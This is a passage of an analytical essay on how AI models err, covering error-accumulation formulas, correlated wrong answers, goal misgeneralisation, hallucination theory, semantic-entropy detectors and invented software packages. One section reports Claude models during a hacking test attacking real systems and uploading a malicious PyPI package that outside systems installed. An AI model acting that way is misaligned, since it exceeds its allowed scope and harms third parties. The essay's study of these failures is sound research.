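Another commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random, so even a perfect player's moves would vary from game to game. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that inconsistent errors can have several causes. A model might lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and weigh it badly. It suggests repeating the early instruction just before the decisive step to see which failures disappear, but it reports no such test.

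Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which comes mostly from questions with known answers and models available in mid-2025. The author who replied to RobertM accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for the safety of much more capable systems.

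### Small errors that accumulate over a long task

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also studied long tasks, but measured only how often the whole answer was right. They chose tasks that repeat a simple step, such as adding long numbers or reversing a list, and looked for a formula relating accuracy to task length.

The obvious formula is (1 − p)^c, which treats the c steps of a task as failing independently, like the close carries in long addition. It did not fit Raju and Netrapalli's data well. Their own formula rests on four assumptions:

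1. On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose settings differ slightly from those of a perfect one.
2. These differences produce an error in the network's internal activity. The network writes a wrong token only if the error exceeds a threshold.
3. The largest error that occurs during a task has q independent components, each following a normal distribution with a mean of zero.
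4. The typical size of each component grows in proportion to the length c, because the network pays a little attention to irrelevant tokens and a longer task has more of them.

The accuracy is then the probability that the largest error stays below the threshold:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x − 1) × e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The formula has two adjustable parameters, r and q. r measures the size of the errors per unit of length, relative to the threshold, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one.

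When q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares the accuracy this gives for r = 0.0001 with the accuracy expected if failures were independent, with the failure probability chosen so that the two match at length 100.

| Length | Errors that build up to a threshold | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

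When errors build up to a threshold, accuracy stays near 100% until they reach it and then falls steeply. Below the threshold, each small error disappears when the network picks a token.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. They usually gave each model 200 problems of each length and chose the r and q that fitted best. In one task, the model had to repeatedly multiply a number by one digit and add another. The best fit for that task was r = 0.0005 and q = 2.8 for DeepSeek R1, and r = 0.000057 and q = 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

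The formula fitted almost every combination of model and task, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy was erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to split the numbers into digits, follow a fixed procedure and write out each step, the formula fitted. This supports their explanation, although the instructions changed several things at once.

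Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in Bie and colleagues' addition test were digit shifts. A digit shift is not an accumulation of small errors, so such shifts might also explain why the formula failed. Bie and colleagues' test differed in that it asked for only the sum, but Raju and Netrapalli have published their data, so other researchers could check the wrong answers in it for digit shifts.

The good fits are only limited evidence for the assumptions. A version of the formula in which errors at different positions are unrelated, and so grow more slowly with length, fitted the data equally well overall. Raju and Netrapalli preferred their version because it gave values of q small enough to interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens. Many other formulas with two adjustable numbers could also produce a level stretch followed by a fall.

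### Noise, failed reasoning or a wrong setting

Shojaee and colleagues had explained such steep falls differently. They tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of disks, and they suggested that the models' reasoning had collapsed.

Raju and Netrapalli gave the models a rule to apply at every step, which made reasoning unnecessary. The position of the last 1 in n, written in binary, determines which disk moves at step n. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves at step 12. The models' accuracy still fell just as steeply and followed the formula, so a steep fall doesn't show that a model has failed to work out a method.

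The same argument applies to multiplication, where accuracy also followed the formula. Dziri and colleagues had concluded from multiplication that models could do single steps but not combine them. Raju and Netrapalli improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by telling it to label each digit with its place by writing the numbers as polynomials, so 352 becomes 3x² + 5x + 2. With these labels, Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them. The labels should make it easier to attend to the right digit, as the explanation requires, but they also change the method of multiplying.

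A wrong setting could also cause a steep fall. The base-27 Collatz network, for example, has a limit of three halvings after one up-step. If that limit varied from input to input, average accuracy would fall along a smooth curve, so we can't tell a wrong setting from accumulated noise by accuracy alone.

The wrong answers could show whether a model lost count of its steps or failed through accumulated noise. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that skipped a number while counting steps would make the right move for step 13 at step 12, the move for step 14 at step 13, and so on. Accumulated noise should produce an occasional wrong disk, with no regular shift afterwards. Raju and Netrapalli marked answers only as right or wrong, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

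Their noise also differs from Hägele and colleagues' variance. It varies between inputs but not between attempts at the same input, like the noise in Wen and colleagues' account of carries. Someone who repeated the same sum would therefore count it as pure bias.

### When different models give the same wrong answer

If models from different companies choose the same wrong answer, the error is unlikely to be an accident of one attempt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published results of two large comparisons of models. For every pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

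| Comparison | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The questions in Helm have four options, three of them wrong, and most of those in the Hugging Face comparison have ten. Nearly all pairs of models agreed more often than they would have by picking at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more than others did. More accurate models also agreed with each other more, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues allowed for company and, where they knew it, design.

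Guessing evenly among the three wrong options gives a low baseline for agreement. If every model ruled out the same wrong option and guessed between the other two, they would agree half the time. Test writers also try to include tempting wrong options. If one wrong option attracted 75% of the wrong answers, and the others 15% and 10%, models that chose independently would agree about 60% of the time, which is the rate in Helm.

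The agreement therefore shows that some wrong options attract many models, but not why. The models may have learned the same false statement from similar training data or followed the same faulty reasoning. The wording of an option may also attract them. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) removed the passages from nine reading-test questions and had GPT-4o answer each question 1,200 times. On three of them, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Bradley then removed the questions as well and told GPT-4o to choose from the list of answers. For one of the three, it still strongly preferred the same option, so that error did not depend on the question.

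Another possible cause is a mistake in the test. Bradley examined 37 models' results on a test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 questions, and on seven of those at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of the seven, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers these cases exceptional, but they show that it can be worth checking the answer key when nearly all models choose the same answer and are marked wrong.

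For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This figure may not be comparable with the 60% in Helm. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the chance rate is much higher than one in three. When only one model fails, the share is always 100%, and when two fail and guess, it averages 67%. Some of the questions were also flawed. Among the ten hardest, two depended on a document the models had not received, one concerned a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one had a contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)".

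Voting provides clearer evidence that the models' failures are related. Manrique and colleagues took the most common answer of the 15 models to each question, and it was right 84% of the time, compared with an average of about 75% for the individual models. If their failures had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The vote did worse than the best single model, which scored 91%, even though at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

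Manrique and colleagues also found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, whichever company had made them. That comparison included right answers, so two very accurate models would look alike even if their errors were unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong.

Shared errors also affect research that uses one model to mark another's answers. In tests by Kim, Garg and colleagues, the marking models scored less accurate models too highly, because a marking model counted a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

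If two models choose the same one of three wrong options, that is weak evidence about what they have learned, because there are so few options to choose from. It would be much more informative if two models both gave 28 instead of 7 in the Collatz task.

### Skilled behaviour with the wrong goal

AI agents, which are programs that choose actions, can also fail consistently. In a well-known example from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

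This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. A commenter on RobertM's post cites the coin game as a case of consistent error. The error is structured because the rule "go to the right-hand end" predicts what the agent will do. It also results from a shortcut, since training never rewarded the agent for telling the coin from the end of the level.

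The agent resembles a Collatz network that does the right arithmetic with the wrong loop length, but this is only an analogy. In the Collatz task, the loop length is a number, and putting the wrong one into the formula gives the network's exact wrong answer. The agent's behaviour does not show that it has a general ability to plan and a separate setting for the goal, because it may have learned running, jumping and going right as a single habit.

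### Evidence that the surroundings were real

Anthropic (2026), *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes how four of the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were instructed to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computers and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

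Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet it had reached as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly classified only about 1% that way.

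Mistaking a real target for a simulated one does not seem to fully explain the model's attack. Anthropic returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, added evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue many times. The share of attempts in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as it had without the added evidence.

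Only telling the model explicitly that the target was on the public internet made a clear difference. It then never continued the upload by its original route, although in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated way to do it. So the false premise mattered, but it cannot have been the only problem. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It withdrew an earlier statement that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

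Another of its experiments resembles the test for forgotten instructions that *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposed. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action. That fell to 55% with one of the model's own turns in between, 45% with two and 40% with three. This suggests that an instruction quickly loses its effect as the model carries on with what it was doing, although a new reminder is not quite the same as an instruction given at the start.

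Repeating an incident also showed how little can be learned from a single run. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its surroundings as real, but it continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic reran parts of the incident. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in all four of its runs. In its reasoning, it identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one.

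These results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, and other language models classified much of the text, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, agreed to investigate independently.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. If we treat the harmful action as the only wrong answer, the Brier calculation gives an error-incoherence of 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the newer models. By that measure the newer models fail less systematically, but they may just be making the same mistake less often.

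## Invented facts: arbitrary guesses or structured ones?

Charton and Narayanan write that their Collatz networks fail in principled ways, whereas large language models often give random solutions. They attribute the difference to training. Language models learn to produce plausible text, while the Collatz networks trained only on true statements. A language model goes wrong when it has too little data to estimate what is plausible, or when plausibility is a poor guide to truth. Plausibility may be enough to get 2 + 2 = 4 right, because people write it constantly, but a wrong total for a long sum looks as plausible as the right one.

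However, the two kinds of model differ in more than the truth of their training examples. Each Collatz question has one right answer, while a request for a biography has many acceptable replies. Chatbots also usually choose their tokens with some randomness, and the Collatz networks did not.

The most important difference may be that a short procedure answers every Collatz question, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from their name. Suppose researchers assigned a random partner to every odd number up to 10^12 and trained a Collatz-style network on 300 million of these pairs. Every training example would be true, every question would have one right answer, and the network would always give its most probable token. It would still get nearly every new question wrong, and none of its errors could be a principled failure, because there would be no procedure to get partly right.

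The contrast is also overstated in the other direction, because language models make principled failures on some tasks that have a procedure. GPT-4, for example, shifted the letters of a cipher the wrong way.

### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining would produce false statements even if the training text contained no errors. They did this by linking the task of generating a valid statement to the task of classifying a given statement as valid or not.

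Take one person's birthday, which has 1 right date and 364 wrong ones. In the classification task, half the test items are the right date and half are wrong dates picked at random. Any language model can act as the classifier. We label a date valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, and invalid otherwise. For this case, the result is:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong labels) − 1/364 − δ

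The term 1/364 is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model produces the statements labelled valid and how often they occur in the training text.

If the training text never mentions this birthday, the model might give every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold, so every date gets the label "invalid". The labels are right for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so 50% of the labels are wrong. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives a wrong-answer rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random date would be wrong.

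Pretraining tends to make δ small because training should raise or lower the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold whenever doing so would fit the text better. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but its δ is large because it no longer reproduces the text. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucination, defined broadly as confident false output, is inevitable. For example, a program could answer some questions using a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

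### The bound from facts seen once

To get an overall error rate, we need to know how often questions will be about facts missing from the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample of text are about people whose birthday the sample mentions only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthday the sample doesn't mention.

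Kalai and colleagues used this to show that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of such birthdays wrong. Their exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts some corrections. With N training statements, of which a share s are the only mention of their fact, it is:

rate of false statements ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20% and N = 100 million, the lower bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or 18% − δ. With a million statements, the last percentage correction grows to 11.8% and the bound falls to 7.7% − δ. They also proved that some perfectly calibrated method has an error rate close to the lower bound, at most 20.1% in the larger example.

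The bound assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others, and that people ask about each one as often as the text mentions it. Under those conditions, the theory predicts the error rate to within a few percentage points, but not which wrong date the model will produce. A model that answered 1 January for every unknown person would be wrong as often as one that spread its answers over the year. But anyone who noticed the habit could predict the first model's answers, as with the image networks that fall back on a constant guess.

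Kalai and colleagues attribute some false outputs to a poor fit between model and task rather than to the arbitrariness of the facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model reads the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so it does not receive the letters separately. But letters can be counted by a procedure, and DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out letter by letter, gets the right answer, 1. Failures on questions of this kind could therefore follow a pattern, unlike failures on questions about birthdays.

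### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining.

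They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is right 80% of the time would lose an average of 1 point per answer (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is right 95% of the time would gain half a point.

Changing how tests are marked would affect how often a model invents an answer, but not what it invents. Kalai and colleagues also argue from incentives, and did not train models under both marking schemes to measure how much of the problem the tests cause.

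### Semantic entropy

If an invented answer is arbitrary, asking again should often produce a different one. Farquhar and colleagues built a detector for confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, on this idea. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and their version, semantic entropy, measures the spread of meanings rather than wordings. It works as follows:

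1. Ask the model the same question ten times, drawing tokens at random.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model decides. If the question is about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the model's probabilities are not available, use the group's share of the ten answers.
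4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Ordinary entropy would treat ten phrasings of "Paris" as ten different answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six language models and five sets of questions. For a pair of questions, one that a model got right and one that it got wrong, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for entropy based on wording and 50% for chance. They also adapted the method to biographies by GPT-4, splitting each biography into separate claims and writing questions for each claim to answer.

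In one of their examples, arbitrary answers still had much in common. They asked Llama 2 what the protein STARD10 does. STARD10 transports lipids, but the model's answers variously said that it regulates a growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, the recombination of chromosomes, or the metabolism of lipids. Someone could have predicted that the next answer would say the protein regulates some process in the cell, but not which process.

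The method can't detect an error that a model repeats every time, because semantic entropy is then 0, just as it is for a consistent right answer. It would miss the self-consistent errors described earlier and every error a Collatz network makes. Farquhar and colleagues say that such errors need other methods.

The method can also raise false alarms. Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. Both were right, but the method put them in different groups and flagged the answer.

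Farquhar and colleagues infer from their results that confabulations are a main category of error. The results support this only loosely, because the score of 79% doesn't measure what share of the errors were arbitrary. The researchers also withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions to make the models confabulate more, so the share may be different in ordinary use.

Newer detectors still compare repeated answers. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, published in 2026, skips the grouping step. It pools the answers, gives each word a probability based on how often it occurs, and treats an answer made of rare words as suspect. Suppose four answers are "painter" and the one under test is "chemist". The method adds 1 to each count, so "painter" gets a probability of 5/7 and "chemist" gets 2/7. If all five answers were "chemist", the word would get a probability of 1 and pass,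 even if it was false. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also from 2026, proposes another measure of uncertainty about meaning, based on the same premise that incompatible answers to one question indicate missing knowledge.

### Software packages that do not exist

Invented software packages provide the best evidence on how often invented content recurs. Programmers use packages of ready-made code from public libraries, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Researchers can check each name against the library's list and do not have to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

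In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 3.6% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, and averaged 21.7% for the open models. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a later summary by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, notes that these models were already dated, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

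The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times.

| How often the same invented name came back | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| In all ten reruns | 43% |
| In two to nine reruns | 15% |
| In one rerun | 3% |
| Never | 39% |

No single recurrence rate can explain both ends of this table. A name with a 9% chance of appearing per attempt would be absent from all ten reruns 39% of the time, but would almost never appear in all ten. So there seem to be at least two kinds of invention. Some names are among many that the model could have produced, while others are almost fixed by the prompt. A detector that looks for answers that change between reruns would miss the second kind.

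The 43% is a share of the invented names users would see, not of all the names a model could invent. A name that appears on every attempt is certain to be in the first-round sample, while a rare one usually isn't.

The fixed names also help answer the objection about random drawing. If inventions came from unlucky draws, they should disappear when the model always gives its most probable token. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested this on Python code. Averaged over the models tested, 24.7% of the packages were invented with ordinary drawing and 19.3% with the most probable token, so most of the invention remained. Giving the models relevant reference material lowered the rate further, to 11.5%, as we would expect if missing knowledge is a major cause.

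A recurring invented name is a structured error only if some rule predicts it from the prompt. One well-known case hints at such a rule. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented package names recurred. One was "huggingface-cli", where the correct name is "huggingface[cli]". Many real packages join a product's name to "cli" (short for "command-line interface") with a hyphen, so a person who half remembered the name might make the same mistake. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. An attacker could do the same with a malicious package.

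One example doesn't establish a rule. To test for one, researchers could write down a few naming conventions in advance, use them to predict which names a model will invent for new prompts, and compare the success rate with that of a guesser who knows only which words are common in package names. None of these studies reports such a test.

Spracklen and colleagues also asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, using a mix of real names and names the models had invented. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that generating a valid answer is harder than recognising one. A model can invent a package name while writing code and still classify it as invalid when asked about it directly.

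### Signals for familiar names

If a model can often classify its invented answers correctly, its internal activity may already indicate that an answer is invented while the model is producing it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the cases in between.

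The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four categories, one pattern was active mostly on known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another mostly on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these signals while the chat version of the smallest model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed its ability to produce that signal, it declined much less often. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when they strengthened the "known" signal.

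The "unknown" signal clearly influences refusals, but strengthening the "known" signal reduced them only slightly overall. The changes were also large, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and their effects were weaker in a bigger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. These tests therefore do not show how often a false "known" signal causes the model to invent facts in normal use.

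They also found a plausible mechanism for the effect. Some attention heads later in the network collect facts from the position of the name. These heads paid less attention to the name when the "unknown" signal was strong, even if the name was familiar.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a summary in the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model declines to answer by default, and signals for a known name suppress the refusal. The model declined to name a paper by a little-known researcher. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The signals for a known name were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

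### How far this resembles a wrong setting

The Karpathy error somewhat resembles a Collatz network's wrong loop length. A mechanism that usually works, "answer if the name is familiar", received a wrong input, because a model can recognize a name without having the fact in question. In another case from the same forum post, Gemma 2 2B was asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower and confidently placed it in Dubai, while the signals for a known name still operated as usual.

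But a false "known" signal for Wilson Brown explains only why the model answers instead of declining, not which facts it makes up. When researchers forced the signal on for an unknown person and asked which sport the person played, Claude named a seemingly random one, sometimes chess. In the Collatz task, by contrast, we can calculate the network's exact answer once we know that it used three halvings instead of five.

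What the model has learned about the subject can narrow its guesses. The paper it credited to Karpathy was a landmark in Karpathy's own field. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, but all the titles concerned algorithms or machine learning. These errors are only weakly structured: a rule such as "a well-known paper in the person's field" would predict them better than a random choice from all papers. They aren't principled failures, because no correct procedure with one wrong setting gives those titles.

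The signal might be more useful for predicting which questions a model will get wrong. In a separate test on an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues looked for patterns that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one ranked a wrong answer above a right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also responded to ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

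### What fine-tuning changes

Ferrando and colleagues found the signals for names using a tool built for Gemma's pretrained version, but the signals also controlled refusals in the chat version. The chat version had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, including some that encouraged it to decline to answer. This suggests that fine-tuning connected an existing signal to a new response, so an unfamiliar name that once led to a guess now leads to a refusal.

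The choice of fine-tuning examples can also make a model invent facts more often. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new facts first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. One possible reason is that examples with unfamiliar facts teach a model to answer confidently when it has no relevant knowledge.

Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned models on code that used only real packages, which cut the share of invented packages by more than 80% but also noticeably lowered the quality of the code. The models may have learned to keep to a short list of safe packages, which would reduce invention without teaching them more about the rest. The study had earlier found that models that named fewer different packages also invented fewer, which fits this explanation.

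These results all concern how often models invent facts, but fine-tuning might also affect what they invent. The image network learned to abstain on unfamiliar pictures because that was the best constant guess under its scoring. If language models behave similarly, their replies to unfamiliar questions should resemble the replies to such questions in their fine-tuning examples. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of a model on different invented answers to the same unfamiliar questions, then asking all the copies about new names.

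### "Hallucinations" or "shameless guesses"

Scott Alexander argues in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that "hallucination" makes these errors sound insane or incomprehensible, when they are the kind of guess anyone makes in an exam. A pupil who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question picks C. The same pupil could write "Thomas Edison" for every question about an inventor and occasionally be right, but would be too embarrassed to invent a whole essay. Embarrassment doesn't stop a language model, and because it is trained to predict the next token, even a guess with a tiny chance of being right is worth making.

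Alexander disputes the argument that such strange errors prove language models are blind pattern-matchers. If the errors are sensible guesses, they don't prove this. Alexander instead treats them as an alignment problem, because training rewards something other than what users want.

Kalai and colleagues make the same comparison with exams, and their theory supports much of this account. An invented birthday is a guess in the precise sense that the model has no information favouring the right date. A model that repeats an invented package name can also be guessing, just as a pupil who always picks C is.

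Alexander is less accurate when he writes that training rewards right guesses and does not punish wrong ones. In pretraining, the penalty depends on how much probability the network gave to the token that came next. If "Smith" follows "Mr." 1% of the time, the network does best by giving it a probability of 1%. A network that gave it 99% would be penalised heavily whenever a different token followed. Pretraining therefore rewards an accurate spread of probabilities, and a definite guess appears only when a program picks one token from that spread. Alexander's description better fits the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, which do not penalise wrong answers.

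For the same reason, the output is not always the model's "real best guess", as Alexander puts it. The model that gave three different birthdays for Kalai can't have given its most probable date each time.

Alexander's claim that the model "knows what it's doing" faces a more serious objection. He bases it on evidence that signals related to deception are active when models make things up, but the findings on familiar names suggest a different explanation in some cases. Claude credited Karpathy with the wrong paper while its signals for a known name were active, so the internal warning was too weak rather than present and ignored. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a certain name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that language models "just don't know they know what they don't know". The package tests give Alexander's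 view more support, because models often recognised their own inventions, though only when asked.

"Guess" also fits some false outputs better than others. A model that repeats a common misconception from its training text is reproducing what it learned, and one that miscounts letters may be following a faulty procedure. Farquhar and colleagues similarly object to "hallucination" because it puts errors with different causes under one name. They also mention the criticism that the word makes software sound human, which applies even more to "shameless."
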